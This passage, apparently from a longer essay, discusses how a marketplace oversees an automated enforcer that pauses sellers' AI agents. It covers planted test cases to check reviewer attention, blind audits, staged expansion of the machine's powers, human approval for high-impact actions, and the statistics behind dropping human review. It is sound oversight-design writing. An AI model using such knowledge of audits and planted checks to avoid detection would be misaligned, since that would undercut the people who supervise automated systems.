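| Share that reviewers notice | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Pauses lifted | 400 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrongful pauses left in place | 100 | About 13 | 450 |

The marketplace can use planted cases to distinguish attentive reviewers from inattentive ones. It pauses 50 of its own test agents that have broken no rule and mixes them into the queue. Attentive reviewers should lift about 40 of these pauses, and inattentive ones about five.

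Dividing the number of pauses lifted by the share of planted cases caught also gives a rough estimate of the real number of mistakes. If the reviewers catch 20 of the 50 planted cases, or 40%, there were about 125 wrongful pauses over the summer. In that case, the detector has improved and the reviewers have become less careful. The estimate will be too low if the planted cases are easier to catch than real ones.

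To check this, experienced staff can judge 300 of the pauses that reviewers upheld, without seeing the software's reasons or the reviewer's verdict. They would expect to find about one mistake if the whole change is due to the detector, and about 27 if it is due to reviewers' inattention. In the second case, the marketplace should review several hundred sellers' pauses again and should not use the 1% figure to justify anything.

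### When to widen or narrow the machine's powers

If the detector had really improved, the marketplace might let the software pause more kinds of agent. The marketplace should change one thing at a time, such as the hourly limit for a single kind, so that it can tell which change caused a new problem. It should keep each change small until another quarter's figures are in. Before the software gets a new power, it can also spend a month recording how it would have used that power.

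Good past figures don't cover new situations. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, a piece on using AI for defence, starts from the problem that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC piece offers a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the least risky ones, which often involve advising a person rather than changing a system. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC says that researchers still need to find ways to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. One of his examples is using AI to analyse traffic records and show that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. The organisation could then let software block a route without cutting off a forgotten customer.

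If the enforcer is an AI agent, general advice on agents also applies to it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners recommend introducing agents in stages and limiting them to low-risk tasks. ASIS International quotes the agencies' guidance as prioritizing "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". According to CyberScoop, the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions and the system's designers to decide which actions those are. An enforcer should therefore not gain new powers automatically when its scores pass a threshold.

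One person on duty should be able to reduce the enforcer's powers at once, but any increase should need approval from the executive who will answer for it. Good reasons to reduce them include a rise in wrongful stops, reviewers missing planted cases, and a drill in which a pause took a day to undo, because each means that mistaken pauses do more harm than the company assumed. A new version of the detector or of the target's model is another good reason, because the old figures were measured on software that is no longer running.

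Narrowing the enforcer's powers also lets real violations continue for longer. The marketplace can reduce that harm by replacing automatic pauses with automatic rate limits instead of switching enforcement off. Some bad test results are a reason to expand the enforcer's powers. If a drill shows that pausing an agent leaves its payments running, the enforcer may also need permission to block the agent's bank login.

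### Removing people after enough agreement

Randall Degges of Snyk would drop human reviewers as their agreement with the machine approaches 100%. He told IT Brew that most engineers decide whether to do so by looking at such a "confidence number". The number is useful, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than it seems to.

Suppose careful reviewers check 300 independent decisions and find no errors. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be about 1%, which at the marketplace would mean 50 wrongful pauses a quarter. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error. The cases must also be independent, because 300 pauses caused by one software update are closer to a single case.

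Whether a 1% tolerance is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake. If a review costs $10, the marketplace can reasonably stop reviewing every case when a mistaken pause costs $50, but not when one costs $200,000.

Most queues mix the two. Suppose one pause in a thousand affects an agent that arranges deliveries of medicine, and the software is always wrong about these agents. It could still be right in up to 99.9% of cases, and a random sample of 300 would have a 74% chance of containing none of these mistakes. Dropping the reviewers would save the marketplace $50,000, but with 5,000 pauses a quarter it would expect five of these mistakes, at a total cost of $1 million if each costs $200,000.

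Degges's method is therefore reasonable for one kind of case at a time, where mistakes do little harm and the cases resemble those that people have already checked. The marketplace could ask sellers to register agents that other people's safety depends on, and send every flag on a registered agent to a person, even if overall agreement is high. It can also test the software on invented cases of this kind, although the value of a clean result would depend on how closely those cases resembled real ones.

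The marketplace should keep checking a random sample of pauses, even in low-stakes cases. Agreement measured last year doesn't reveal a fault that appeared last week, and agreement can't be measured at all once nobody reviews the pauses. Checking 300 pauses a quarter at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, less than two weeks of one reviewer's time.
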